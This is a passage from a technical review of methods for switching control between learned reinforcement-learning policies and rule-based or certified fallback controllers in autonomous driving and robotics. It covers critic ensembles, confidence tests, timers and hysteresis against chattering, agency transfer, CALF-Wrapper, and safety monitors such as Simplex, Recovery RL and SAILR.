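Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car turning left across traffic at a T-junction without lights. Their fallback controller is a rule-based planner that generates seven candidate paths ten times a second, predicts where the other vehicles will go and picks the lowest-cost path that avoids a collision. If every path leads to a collision, it brakes. The learned policy chooses among the same seven paths and the braking option.

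Their method, uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning (UBRL), trains ten critics instead of one. Each starts from different random weights and trains on its own random selection of about 80 per cent of the recorded steps. The ten estimates tend to converge where data is plentiful and stay apart where it is scarce. The learned policy gets control only if its action passes three tests:

- More than a set share of the critics score it above the planner's action.
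- Its average score over the ten critics is at least as high as the planner's.
- The critics have trained often enough on both actions in similar states.

The reward is 1 for completing the turn and 0 for a collision or for getting stuck, so a Q-value is roughly the probability of success, discounted for delay. Suppose the learned policy proposes to go, the planner proposes to wait, and all ten critics value waiting at 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, going needs at least six votes. If there is enough training data to pass the third test, the outcome depends on the estimates for going:

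| Estimates for going | Votes | Average | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.90, one at 0.60 | 9 | 0.87 | Learned policy |
| Four at 0.95, six at 0.65 | 4 | 0.77 | Fallback controller |
| Seven at 0.80, three at 0.20 | 7 | 0.62 | Fallback controller |

In the second row, comparing averages would send the car into the junction because four estimates are very high. In the third, a vote alone would send it in, even though three critics predict that going will probably fail.

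The vote doesn't remove the bias towards the learned policy, because UBRL proposes whichever action gets the most votes. If all eight options were equally good and every vote were a coin toss, each alternative to the planner's action would get six or more votes 38 per cent of the time. If the votes for different alternatives were also independent, at least one of the seven would do so 96 per cent of the time. Requiring nine votes would cut this to 7 per cent. The real bias should be smaller, since each critic uses the same estimate of the planner's action in all seven comparisons.

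The third test is needed because ten critics can give similar estimates by chance for a situation that none of them was trained on. Zhou and colleagues examined three situations where they knew the true values because the episode was about to end. The variance of the estimates was 0.005 after 431 rounds of training on the situation and 0.017 after none. The variance was higher without training, as it should be, but the count separates the two cases much more clearly. To count similar states, though, UBRL divides the range of each measurement into ten bands, so the number of combinations grows tenfold with every measurement added.

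The critics are trained as if the fallback planner acts from the next step on, so they estimate the fallback's values and leave out the benefit of any manoeuvre that needs the learned policy to act for several steps in a row.

### Results, and the cost of a strict threshold

Zhou and colleagues saved versions of the system during 300,000 training steps and tested them over 1,000 attempts at the turn. UBRL's success rate rose from 67.2 to 94.8 per cent and stayed above the planner's throughout. A policy trained without the planner was worse than the planner until about 120,000 steps.

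In one recorded drive, the learned policy started in control. After 0.2 seconds it proposed to continue through the junction. The critics had no training data for that action, and the variance of their estimates rose to nearly four times its earlier level. The planner took over and braked almost to a standstill, which avoided a possible collision with another turning car. The learned policy regained control at 0.6 seconds and completed the turn.

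These results show that the tests can protect someone who uses a half-trained policy, but they don't show that the policy can learn safely on a road. During training, the agent takes the planner's action until its critics agree about that action's value, and then tries other actions without the three tests. The success rate also counts a collision and a stuck car as equal failures, so replacing ten stuck cars with five collisions would raise it. Zhou and colleagues don't report the two separately.

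In experiments with the final version of the learned policy, voting thresholds below 0.4 made little difference, probably because the other tests already determined which controller acted. Above 0.4, the learned policy acted less often and success fell. At 1, the planner always drove, because the share of votes can't exceed 1. The learned policy was already good by this stage, so a strict threshold had few mistakes to prevent. Repeating the experiment on an early version would show how much a strict vote helps when the policy is still poor.

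A strict threshold does more harm if it also governs training. A good action can then go untried because its value estimates still vary too much, even if their average is right. Without trying it, the system can't collect the data that would bring the estimates closer together. The optimistic switch of Balazadeh and colleagues instead gives an agent another turn when its value is uncertain.

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) measures a similar trade-off with a test that decides whether to accept a new version of the whole driving policy. Among confidence levels of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, stricter levels led to steadier improvement but fewer updates, because the agent had to collect more data before finding a version that passed.

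Members of Zhou's group have also worked with a real car, building on a simulation study by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021), *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*. In that study, the learned policy intervenes only if the rule-based policy seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. The confidence estimate uses the central limit theorem, by which the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of records. On a simulated two-lane roundabout, the combination outperformed either policy alone.

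*Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version, tested in simulation and on an experimental vehicle and demonstrated at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. It learns from data collected while driving, without long training beforehand. Cao, Jiang and colleagues report that it matched or outperformed the default driving policy at every stage. Beyond beating a fallback controller, they want further training never to make the car worse.

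### Comparing whole return distributions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, use a single critic that predicts a bell curve of possible returns for each action. The centre of the curve is the Q-value, and its width σ is the standard deviation of the return. If the two returns are independent, the probability that the learned policy's action leads to the higher one is

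$$P=\Phi\left(\frac{Q(s,a^{L})-Q(s,a^{F})}{\sqrt{\sigma_L^2+\sigma_F^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The learned policy acts only if P is greater than 1 − δ. With δ at 0.5 this is the ordinary Q-value comparison. Li and colleagues set δ to 0.15, so P must exceed 0.85.

Suppose the learned policy's action is ahead by 2 points. If both curves have a width of 1, P is 0.92 and the learned policy acts. Increasing both widths to 2 lowers P to 0.76, so the fallback controller acts. The rule works like the margin discussed earlier, but the required lead grows where returns are less predictable.

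Returns can be unpredictable even when the critic is reliable. If traffic makes returns vary with a standard deviation of 10 whichever action the car takes, a lead of 2 points gives a P of only 0.56. Even a perfectly trained critic would then leave the fallback controller in charge, and more data wouldn't help. The critic may also predict a narrow curve for an action it has never seen. Zhou and colleagues also distinguish randomness on the road from gaps in training, and they designed their ten critics to detect the gaps.

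The fallback controller here is a trained network. For the first 50,000 steps, a person supervises the simulated car and takes over when necessary, and the network learns to prefer the person's actions to the ones they replaced. A copy of this network then trains on reward for another 950,000 steps, while the original serves as the fallback.

The final system reached its destination in 91 per cent of test drives, compared with 83 per cent for the human-guided policy and 97 per cent for the human demonstrations. It averaged 176 collisions during training. The best ordinary reinforcement-learning method had about 7,440 and a success rate of 77 per cent.

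Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see how far performance fell when training on reward began:

| Version | Fall in performance |
|---|---|
| Learned policy always acts | 70% |
| Comparison of Q-values only (δ = 0.5) | 50% |
| Confidence test (δ = 0.15) | 20% |

This is the most direct evidence that a confidence test improves on a bare comparison. The evidence on collisions is weaker. The bare comparison led to about 200 collisions in training and the full method averaged 176, but that difference is smaller than the spread of about 32 across the full method's three runs.

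Li and colleagues also state a lower bound on the combined policy's return, but it can't be right for the δ they use. When δ is below 0.5, the formula guarantees that the combination beats the fallback controller by an amount that grows with the assumed upper limit on σ, so just assuming a looser limit would strengthen the guarantee. The guarantee for exact fallback values doesn't apply here either, because their critic estimates values as if the learned policy acts next.

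Finally, they trained a vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University, with a person ready to take over. It completed the training route and, on a new route, handled obstacles and a busy junction. They didn't compare switching rules on the road, so the drives provide little evidence about the confidence test itself.

### How noise makes control flip

Raising a threshold only moves the point at which control switches between the learned policy and the fallback. Near the new threshold, a small measurement error can still change which controller acts. Rapid switching of this kind is called *chattering*.

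de Priester and Sanfelice (2025), in *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching*, illustrate it with a point that moves along a line. There are targets at −1 and 1, and either will do. One policy always heads for the left target and the other for the right. Every 0.05 seconds, a switching rule picks the policy with the higher estimated value, which near the middle means the policy whose target is closer. These are values of whole policies, assuming that the chosen one keeps control, so the comparison resembles Q2RL's more than IBRL's.

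Suppose the point is at 0 and the sensor reads 0.3 too high. The rule picks the right-hand policy, and the point moves about 0.035 to the right. If the next reading is 0.3 too low, the rule picks the left-hand policy, and the point moves about 0.037 back. If the errors keep alternating, the point stays near the middle indefinitely, although either policy alone would have reached a target.

Near the middle the two policies are about equally good, and the harm comes from switching between them, not from the value estimates. Noise can trap the system like this only if each policy undoes the other's progress. At the wall in the shadow-mode task, an occasional switch to the fallback controller would waste a step, but the robot would keep its sideways progress. Alternating errors are also close to a worst case, since random errors would sometimes favour the same side for long enough to let the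 point escape.

### Holding a decision for a minimum time

The remedy that de Priester and Sanfelice propose is a timer. After each switch, the chosen policy keeps control for a holding time that the system calculates in advance. It uses a model of the motion, without noise, to predict where the chosen policy will lead. The holding time ends at the first moment when another policy's value is predicted to be better by a set fraction μ:

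$$\frac{V_{\text{other}}-V_{\text{chosen}}}{|V_{\text{chosen}}|}\ge\mu$$

If this doesn't happen within a maximum time, the policy keeps control for that time, then continues until another policy has a higher value.

In the example on the line, μ is 0.1 and the maximum is 0.5 seconds. In that time the point moves nearly 0.4 from the middle, so an error of 0.3 can no longer make the wrong target look closer. De Priester and Sanfelice suggest a maximum longer than the noise size divided by the top speed, which is 0.3 seconds here. This is only a lower bound, because the point slows as it approaches its target and has moved just 0.26 after 0.3 seconds.

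They prove that the combined system converges on the targets with a minimum positive time between switches, even with small measurement errors. The proof requires every policy to reach its own target from any starting point, and its value to rise steadily as it gets closer. A fallback controller that gets stuck at a wall doesn't meet these conditions. The proof also doesn't establish how much noise the system can tolerate. The bare comparison could switch at most once every 0.05 seconds and still got stuck, so a minimum time between switches isn't enough by itself.

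The larger test simulated four policies and four targets on a plane, with and without noise. The bare comparison chattered and sometimes failed to reach any target, and it chattered from at least one starting point even without noise. A fixed holding time of 0.5 seconds worked from most starting points but could trap the system between regions that favoured different policies. The calculated holding time led to a target from every starting point tested. It is never longer than the fixed one, so its advantage must come from allowing a switch sooner when another policy is about to become clearly better.

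Holding times could be dangerous in a car. In the UBRL example, the planner had to brake 0.2 seconds after the learned policy had been in control, and a half-second hold could have delayed the braking. The calculated hold would have ended in time only if the model had predicted the danger. If the fallback controller is safer, a designer could let it take over immediately and apply the holding time only before control returns to the learned policy.

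### Separate thresholds for taking and returning control

Another way to prevent chattering is to use a different threshold for switching in each direction, which is called *hysteresis*. For example, the learned policy might take control when its Q-value exceeds the fallback's by more than 2 points and keep control until its Q-value falls below the fallback's. If noise shifts the measured difference by less than 1 point either way, noise alone can't make control flip back and forth. The penalties that Balazadeh and colleagues apply for changing drivers create a similar gap between thresholds.

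*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, August 2026) applies separate thresholds to a real two-armed robot whose fallback is a human operator. One score measures how closely the camera images match moments from the trajectories used to train the policy. The other measures how much the policy's proposed movements differ from those recorded at similar moments. Neither score is a Q-value or predicts reward.

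Tang and Zhi set the thresholds using six held-out expert demonstrations. While the policy has control, the system rejects a proposal if either its visual match or its movement difference falls in the worst 5 per cent of scores from those demonstrations. While the operator has control, the cutoff is the worst 30 per cent, so the policy has to meet a stricter standard to regain control. The two percentages aren't on the same scale, because the system compares proposals with nearby stages of the task while the policy has control, but with all stages while the operator does. It searches more widely then because the operator may have moved the task forward.

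Switching in either direction also requires two consecutive evaluations to agree. If each evaluation had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing during normal operation, two in a row would fail with probability 1 in 400. Consecutive evaluations are likely to be similar, so the real protection is weaker. It is weakest when control returns to the policy, because those evaluations are a thirtieth of a second apart, compared with a fifth of a second in the other direction.

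To test the handovers, Tang and Zhi moved a box by 5 centimetres in ten trials and left it in place in ten normal trials. The system called the operator after every failed grasp, returned control correctly each time and never interrupted a normal trial. Another method, which used the same novelty threshold to call the operator and to return control to the policy, interrupted nine of its ten normal trials. After the operator handed back control, the novelty score could cross the threshold again, immediately triggering another handover to the operator. Requiring more consecutive evaluations before the policy regained control delayed this but did not prevent it.

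The rival method also used a different score, and Tang and Zhi didn't test their own scores with a single threshold. The trials are therefore stronger evidence for the whole system than for separate thresholds. Ten normal trials without a false alarm are also compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 26 per cent.

The operator's corrections then served as training data. Over seven tasks, the policy's average success without help rose from 30.9 to 80.0 per cent after two rounds, compared with 68.6 per cent when the operator decided when to take over and hand back. The automatic rule also took less of the operator's time, about 123 seconds per task instead of 180. Tang and Zhi suggest that people hand back control too late, which adds examples of situations the policy can already handle.

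## Handing over control as the critic's estimates improve

The rules for cars and robot arms in the last two sections mostly compare the learned policy's score with the fallback controller's, or with thresholds set from demonstrations. Two 2026 papers with overlapping authors instead let the learned policy act when the critic's estimate of its return is clearly higher than the best estimate recorded so far in the same episode. The critic never scores the fallback's action. Bolychev and colleagues use this rule during training and remove the fallback by the end. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, apply it to a finished policy and keep the fallback permanently.

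Both methods also give the learned policy control at random, with a probability that follows a schedule. Knowing how well a schedule works alone helps in judging what the critic contributes.

### One handover per episode

In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), an existing policy, the guide, takes the first *h* steps of each episode and the learned policy takes the rest. *h* starts at the full length of the episode and shrinks whenever the measured performance of the two policies together reaches a set threshold, until the learned policy controls the whole episode.

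The benefit is easiest to see in a task like a combination lock, where each of twenty steps has one right choice out of two and only a complete sequence earns a reward. Random choices find the sequence about once in a million attempts. If the guide gets the first nineteen steps right, the learner has an even chance of getting the last one right. Once it has learned that step, the guide can hand over one step earlier, so the learner has only the nineteenth choice left to find. The same process continues back to the first step.

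Uchendu and colleagues prove that a guide can reduce the experience a learner needs from exponential in the episode's length to polynomial. The guide may choose bad actions, but it has to visit the states that an optimal policy would visit. The fallback controller in the wall example doesn't meet this condition, because it never gets past the wall. It would still get the learner across the open floor, but the learner would have to find the way around the wall and the rest of the route without help.

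Uchendu and colleagues also tested a version that draws *h* at random for every episode, much like the random opening stretch in shadow mode. On a simulated task of grasping a particular object, with a guide trained on only 20 demonstrations, the schedule reached 54 per cent success and the random version 53 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the same learning algorithm without a guide. Learning was faster early on with the schedule. In a medium-sized maze, with a guide trained on 100,000 recorded steps, the schedule scored 87, the random version 56 and the algorithm without a guide 33. With a million recorded steps, all three scored around 90. Uchendu and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit may come from the states the guide reaches, not from the order in which the learner meets them.

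The guide can't correct mistakes the learner makes after the handover. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) describes a related option, in which a teacher supplies an extra training signal that fades out once the learner improves reliably.

### Beating the record

In the agency-transfer method of Bolychev and colleagues, control can change at any step:

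$$a=a^{L}\ \text{if}\ Q(s,a^{L})\ge Q^{\dagger}+\nu\ \text{ or }\ U\le p\,\lambda^{k},\ \text{otherwise}\ a^{F}$$

The record $Q^{\dagger}$ is the highest estimate that has passed the first test in this episode, and ν is the margin by which a new estimate must exceed it. *U* is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and *k* counts the steps since the episode began. The learned policy therefore has a random chance *p* of acting at the first step, and λ, a number below 1, reduces this chance at every later step.

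Here is a short episode with invented numbers, where ν is 1, *p* is 0.9 and λ is 0.5:

| Step *k* | Estimate | Needed to pass | Random chance | Draw *U* | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Anything | 0.90 | 0.95 | Learned policy |
| 1 | 24 | 21 | 0.45 | 0.70 | Learned policy |
| 2 | 24.5 | 25 | 0.23 | 0.60 | Fallback controller |
| 3 | 23 | 25 | 0.11 | 0.05 | Learned policy |
| 4 | 22 | 25 | 0.06 | 0.40 | Fallback controller |
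| 5 | 26 | 25 | 0.03 | 0.80 | Learned policy |

The record starts at minus infinity, so the learned policy always takes the first step. At step 2 the estimate rises by less than the margin. At step 3 the learned policy acts only because of the draw, and the record stays at 24. It makes no difference whether the fallback's action at step 2 was worth 10 or 30.

This test is weaker than it may look. A robot's expected return usually rises as it approaches its target, whichever controller is acting, so the learned policy can keep control on a stretch where the fallback would do better. The fallback can also keep control too long at a wall. If the test fails once while the fallback is pushing the robot against the wall, it will keep failing, because the robot's position doesn't change and the critic's estimate barely does. Only a lucky draw can then free the robot, and the chance of one shrinks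 at every step.

The random chance also reverses the jump-start order, so the learned policy is most active at the beginning of an episode and the fallback finishes it. With one experiment's settings, *p* = 0.8 and λ = 0.995, the chance falls from 80 per cent at the first step to about 7 per cent by step 500. Jump-start training places the learner close to the reward, whereas agency transfer leaves the fallback time to correct the learner's mistakes.

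### How the fallback disappears

After each episode, a formula raises *p* in a straight line towards 1. It then sets λ so that the expected number of steps from random draws alone,

$$p\,(1+\lambda+\lambda^{2}+\dots+\lambda^{T-1})$$

also grows in a straight line, from a small starting value to the whole episode of *T* steps. In a 1,500-step episode with the settings above, the draws give the learned policy about 160 steps at first. Halfway through the handover they give it about 830, and the chance falls only from 0.9 at the first step to about 0.31 at the last. When *p* and λ both reach 1, every draw succeeds and the fallback never acts again.

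The formula depends only on how many training steps have passed, so even a policy that had learned nothing would get full control on schedule. The critic's test can let the learned policy act on extra steps before then, but it can't delay the full handover. Jump-start training instead waits until performance is good enough before handing over control.

As long as λ is below 1 and the critic's estimates have an upper limit, a fallback that reaches the goal from every state with probability at least 1 − ε gives a combination that does the same, given unlimited time. Each pass of the critic's test raises the record by at least ν, so there can be only finitely many passes. The random draws succeed about *p*/(1 − λ) times in total. After the last pass or successful draw, the fallback acts for ever and reaches the goal with at least that probability.

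The argument holds even if the critic is inaccurate, because it only limits how often the learned policy can interrupt. But this limit is too loose to guarantee much about an episode of ordinary length. If the estimates could rise by 100 points in an episode, the margin of 0.01 used in the experiments would allow about 10,000 passes, several times the length of the longest episode. Bolychev and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation of what they observed, not as a guarantee.

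Once the fallback has gone, a different bound applies. Suppose the combination settles within a distance *d* of the goal with probability at least 1 − ε, and that the learned policy's path departs from the combination's by at most Δ on average, measured at the widest point. Then for any extra distance δ,

$$P(\text{learned policy settles within } d+\delta)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon-\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

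With ε at 0.01, Δ at 0.05 and δ at 0.5, the bound is 89 per cent. Getting Δ that small is difficult because Bolychev and colleagues measure it between independent runs from the same starting state. In a task with random events, even two runs of the same policy would diverge.

### An underwater vehicle and a treasure

The method was tested on two simulated tasks. In the first, an underwater vehicle has to reach an opening at the surface, and its fallback steers straight there through a contaminated area, where the vehicle loses 5 points per step. In the second, a robot moving at constant speed can earn 50 points by catching a moving treasure before driving to its goal. Its fallback ignores the treasure.

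Training lasted 3 million steps, with the fallback removed after 2.7 million, and used ten random seeds per method. The learning algorithms were soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, the two-critic successor to DDPG from Fujimoto and colleagues. The table gives the share of episodes that reached the goal in the last 300,000 steps:

| Task and algorithm | Agency transfer | Residual learning | From scratch |
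|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, TD3 | 99.2% | 95.6% | 76.4% |
| Underwater vehicle, SAC | 99.5% | 99.1% | 90.3% |
| Treasure, TD3 | 94.1% | 76.2% | 31.7% |
| Treasure, SAC | 85.1% | 66.6% | 11.0% |

The agency-transfer policy's returns matched or exceeded those of the other methods. Its lead over the residual method on the treasure task is more impressive because the residual method still had the fallback at this stage and the agency-transfer policy didn't. On the underwater task with SAC, the two methods' returns were level.

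The fallbacks reached the goal every time. Without them, the treasure robot with SAC misses its goal in about one episode in seven, but it catches the treasure in more than 99 per cent of episodes, compared with 17 per cent for the fallback. The underwater vehicle's deepest intrusion into the contaminated area fell from 0.54 to 0.01 or less.

On the underwater task, removing the fallback earlier led to fewer arrivals. Bolychev and colleagues attribute this to the learned policy having too little practice with the fallback's support.

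### Wrapping a finished policy

CALF-Wrapper applies the same idea after training. CALF stands for "critic as a Lyapunov function". A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls as a system approaches its target, so showing that it keeps falling proves the system will get there. Here the critic's estimate with its sign reversed plays a similar role. The original CALF algorithm learned while it ran and solved a constrained optimisation problem at every step. The wrapper does neither, because the learned policy, the critic and the fallback are fixed.

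It works from *V*(*s*), the critic's estimate of the return if the learned policy acts alone from state *s*. For an algorithm such as TD3, whose critics score actions, this is the score of the learned policy's own action. Each episode runs as follows:

1. Set the record $V^{\dagger}$ to the estimate for the starting state.
2. If the system is in the goal region, let the fallback act.
3. Elsewhere, let the learned policy act if *V*(*s*) is at least $V^{\dagger}+\nu$, and raise the record to *V*(*s*).
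4. If that test fails, let the learned policy act with probability *p*λᵗ at step *t*, and otherwise let the fallback act.

The guarantee and its proof are nearly the same as before. If the fallback reaches the goal from every starting state with probability at least 1 − ε, the critic's estimates have an upper limit, and the random chances add up to a finite number, then the wrapped system also reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε. A designer can enforce the upper limit by clipping the critic's output at the highest return the task allows, and can keep the sum finite by keeping λ below 1.

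Malaniya and colleagues also bound how long this takes. Suppose the fallback needs 50 uninterrupted steps to bring the system close to the goal, and the learned policy acts at most 20 times. Those 20 steps divide the rest of the episode into at most 21 stretches, so the first 1,050 steps must include at least 50 fallback steps in a row. The full theorem uses this counting argument to give a probability of arriving by a given time. It requires a known rate at which the fallback closes the distance on average, a continuous critic and a further limit on where the random draws may apply.

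The guarantee covers only eventual arrival. Malaniya and colleagues state that it doesn't rule out collisions or other constraint violations. For example, a delivery robot that hit parked cars on the way would still satisfy the guarantee if it arrived. If the learned policy damages the robot so badly that the fallback can't continue, the first assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

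The guarantee of reaching the goal also doesn't bound the return. CALF-Wrapper can reach the goal every time and still earn a far lower return than the fallback alone, whereas the switching rule analysed earlier can't do worse than the fallback if it has exact values for it.

### Four tasks and three stages of training

The experiments add two balancing tasks to the underwater vehicle and the treasure robot. One uses a pendulum, and the other a cart with a pole that must be swung upright. For each task, Malaniya and colleagues took a weak, an intermediate and a strong version of the learned policy from one training run, together with its critic. They ran 100 trials with each of six settings of the random schedule. The "Conservative" setting has no random draws. "Guarded" is designed to give the learned policy at least 10 per cent of steps, and the most permissive setting is designed to give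 it at least 95 per cent.

The comparison method was constrained training, which penalises the learner for missing the goal and raises the penalty while it fails more than 5 per cent of the time. These are the average returns with the strong policies, with the share of trials that reached the goal in brackets:

| Task | Fallback alone | Learned policy alone | CALF-Wrapper, Guarded | Constrained training |
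|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 (100%) | −341 (77%) | −203 (100%) | −274 (100%) |
| Pole on cart | −763 (100%) | −625 (92%) | −481 (100%) | −557 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 (100%) | −539 (100%) | −498 (100%) | −577 (100%) |

On the treasure task, the Guarded setting raised the fallback's return from −30 to 33 and reached the goal in every trial. The fallback still acted on 56 per cent of steps in that task and about 84 per cent in the three tasks in the table.

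With weak policies, however, the wrapper's return was significantly better than the fallback's in only 1 of 24 comparisons across all tasks and settings, and significantly worse in 15. On the underwater task, the Guarded setting still reached the goal every time, but its return was −1,889, almost three times as bad as the fallback's. The critic's test offered little protection, since the return was −1,148 even with no random draws. The critic came from the same early stage of training as the policy, so its estimates of progress were probably as poor as the policy's actions.

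With a weak policy, eventually reaching the goal can take longer than a trial allows. Under the most permissive setting, 2 per cent of trials with the weak pendulum policy reached the goal. Random draws would have given the learned policy control for about 1,900 steps before dying out, but each trial ended after 200. The Guarded setting allows about 20 such steps, and every trial in every experiment reached the goal under it. Malaniya and colleagues recommend it as the default, which is reasonable. However, a hundred successes in a hundred trials are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3 per cent, and the results for each task depend on a single training run.

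Once training had finished, policies from constrained training were nearly as reliable as the wrapper, reaching the goal in at least 99 per cent of trials on each of the four tasks, and they need no fallback. Early in training, they reached the goal in 0, 97, 1 and 79 per cent of trials. The wrapper's main advantage is therefore that people can use a policy before its training is complete, provided they have a dependable fallback.

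### Thresholds and noisy critics

Malaniya and colleagues suggest setting the margin ν to the difference between the highest and lowest one-step reward inside the goal region, which was between 0.016 and 0.05 on these tasks. They tested margins from 1/16 to 1,024 times this value, using the strong policies and no random draws. The system reached the goal in every trial. Returns on the underwater and treasure tasks were stable up to about 16 times the suggested margin and then fell. Returns on the pendulum task were stable up to about 256 times the suggested margin, while those on the pole-on-a-cart task fell irregularly as the margin grew.

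They also added random noise to the critic's estimate at each step. With noise 20 times the size of the margin, returns changed little. At 200 times, the underwater vehicle's return fell from −560 to −658 and the treasure robot's from 23 to −22, both close to the fallback's return on its own. The goal-reaching rate stayed at 100 per cent throughout. On the pendulum, 200 times the margin is only about 3 points, while a good episode returns about −200.

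Noise in the critic's estimates makes this rule more cautious, and the fallback share did generally rise with noise. In a Q-value comparison, an overestimate of the learned policy's action gives that policy control. Under this rule, a single overestimate gives the policy control for only one step, then leaves a record that accurate estimates can't beat, so the fallback acts for most of the remaining episode. Independent noise doesn't test for consistent errors, which would be more dangerous, such as a critic rating a dead end more highly the closer the robot gets to it.

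### What the critic's test adds to a schedule

The goal-reaching guarantee would hold equally well without the critic's test, if only the random draws could give the learned policy control, so any benefit from the test must be in the returns.

Bolychev and colleagues tested this by setting ν to infinity during training, so that the critic's test never passed after the first step and control depended almost entirely on the schedule. Learning still succeeded, but returns were lower or at best comparable, and usually more variable. They conclude that the test is essential. But the learned policy also acted on fewer steps without the test, especially in the treasure task, so the improvement with the test could come from extra practice rather than from the critic's timing.

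In another of their experiments, they gave the learned policy many more random steps from the start of training on the underwater task, and returns got worse, so extra practice isn't always good. But that change was extreme. By the schedule's formula, it raised the share of a full-length episode that random draws initially gave the learned policy from about 11 to 70 per cent. A modest increase might have worked as well as the critic's test.

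CALF-Wrapper's Conservative setting shows the effect of the critic's test more clearly, because it differs from the fallback alone only in the steps where the critic lets the policy act. With strong policies, those steps improved returns significantly on three of the four tasks. They made no significant difference on the pole and cart, but adding random draws raised the return there from −665 to −481 and also improved the average return on the other three tasks. A good policy seems to help when it acts early in the episode, with or without the critic's approval.

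The treasure task gives the best reason to think that the timing matters. Just before the robot catches the treasure, an accurate critic's estimate is close to 50. Afterwards the bonus is gone and every remaining reward is zero or negative, so the estimate can't beat the record again. From then on, the critic's test leaves control to the fallback, which reliably drives to the goal. A schedule that depends only on the step number can't time this switch correctly, because the robot catches the moving treasure at a different time in each episode.

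Neither team reports the experiment that would settle the question, which would give the learned policy the same number of steps at similar points in the episode, with and without the critic's test. Neither team ran jump-start training on these tasks either, so there is no direct evidence on whether returning control to the fallback within an episode works better than handing over to the learned policy once.

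## When a safety monitor decides, and whether agents come to depend on it

CALF-Wrapper guarantees that a system eventually reaches its goal but doesn't rule out collisions on the way. A safety monitor, by contrast, gives control to the fallback controller when the learned policy's action could lead to harm, and otherwise lets the learned policy act, even if that earns little reward.

The monitor's test is outside the learned policy, so the agent can't collapse to the fallback by choosing to defer, as it did in shadow mode. But if the monitor corrects every dangerous action during training, the agent may never learn to avoid those actions, and may be unsafe without the monitor.

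### The Simplex design

The classic monitor is Simplex, from the 1990s. It has a region of safe states, a backup controller certified to keep the system inside that region, and a switch that hands control to the backup when the system is about to leave it. The backup can be slow or wasteful at the task as long as it is safe.

The safe region has to exclude states where nothing has gone wrong yet but harm is already unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a wall at 50 kilometres per hour cannot stop in time if it is only two metres away. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to set the boundary. An explicit monitor uses a formula fixed in advance, such as a speed limit that tightens near the target. An implicit monitor predicts where the proposed action leads, simulates the backup controller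 from there, and allows the action only if the simulated system stays safe. The implicit monitor doesn't need a formula for the boundary, but it takes more computation at every step.

### Switching on a learned estimate of risk

Simplex requires engineers to know the danger in advance. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, instead train a critic to estimate it:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{t}\,c_t\Big]$$

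Here $c_t$ is 1 if the system breaks a safety rule at step *t*, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The sum is the probability, discounted for delay, of a violation if the combined policy keeps acting. When the critic's estimate for the learned policy's action exceeds a threshold ε, control passes to a recovery policy, which is trained to favour actions with low estimated risk. The critic and the recovery policy first train on recorded violations, which people can stage under supervision.

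On six simulated tasks, the ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot steering past obstacles by camera, it was 3 times as high, with three training runs per method. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred, so the usual failure was a recovery that came too late or didn't work, rather than a missed warning.

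The learned policy's training data records the action it proposed, even when the recovery policy acted. Shadow mode follows the opposite rule, but here the learned policy has to learn that an unsafe proposal leads to a recovery. When Thananjeyan and colleagues stored the executed action instead, the agent rarely completed its task.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compare the risk of the agent's action with the risk of the backup's. Their method, SAILR, gives the backup control when the difference exceeds a threshold η. These invented risks show how the two rules can disagree:

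| Risk of agent's action | Risk of backup's action | Recovery RL, ε = 0.2 | SAILR, η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.01 | Agent acts | Backup acts |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | Recovery policy acts | Agent acts |

In the second row the backup is the more dangerous choice, so giving it control would restrict exploration without making the system safer.

SAILR compares Q-values with a margin, η, but the Q-values estimate the risk of failure instead of reward. If the critic's estimates of the backup's risk are exact, the combined policy's probability of failure exceeds the backup's by at most η/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, this bound is 10 percentage points when η is 0.001. When η is 0.01, it is 100 points, which any policy satisfies.

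SAILR discourages dependence by ending the agent's record of an episode when the backup takes over and adding a reward of −1. The real system continues under the backup, but the agent learns that it loses all later reward if it triggers the switch. Wagener and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way can be nearly as safe without the monitor, if its return in the penalised task is close enough to the best possible.

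The return must be very close to the best return for the bound on failure to be useful. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with γ at 0.99 the highest possible return is 100. A shortfall of 0.05 from the best return can add as much as 5 percentage points to the bound, and a shortfall of 1 makes it useless.

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 divides this addition by 100 for the same shortfall, although the shortfall may grow. The larger penalty also roughly doubles the bound on the reward lost when a better policy would sometimes have triggered the monitor. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had far fewer unsafe training episodes than standard safe-learning methods, and its final policies operated safely without the monitor.

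### Testing 880 agents with and without the monitor

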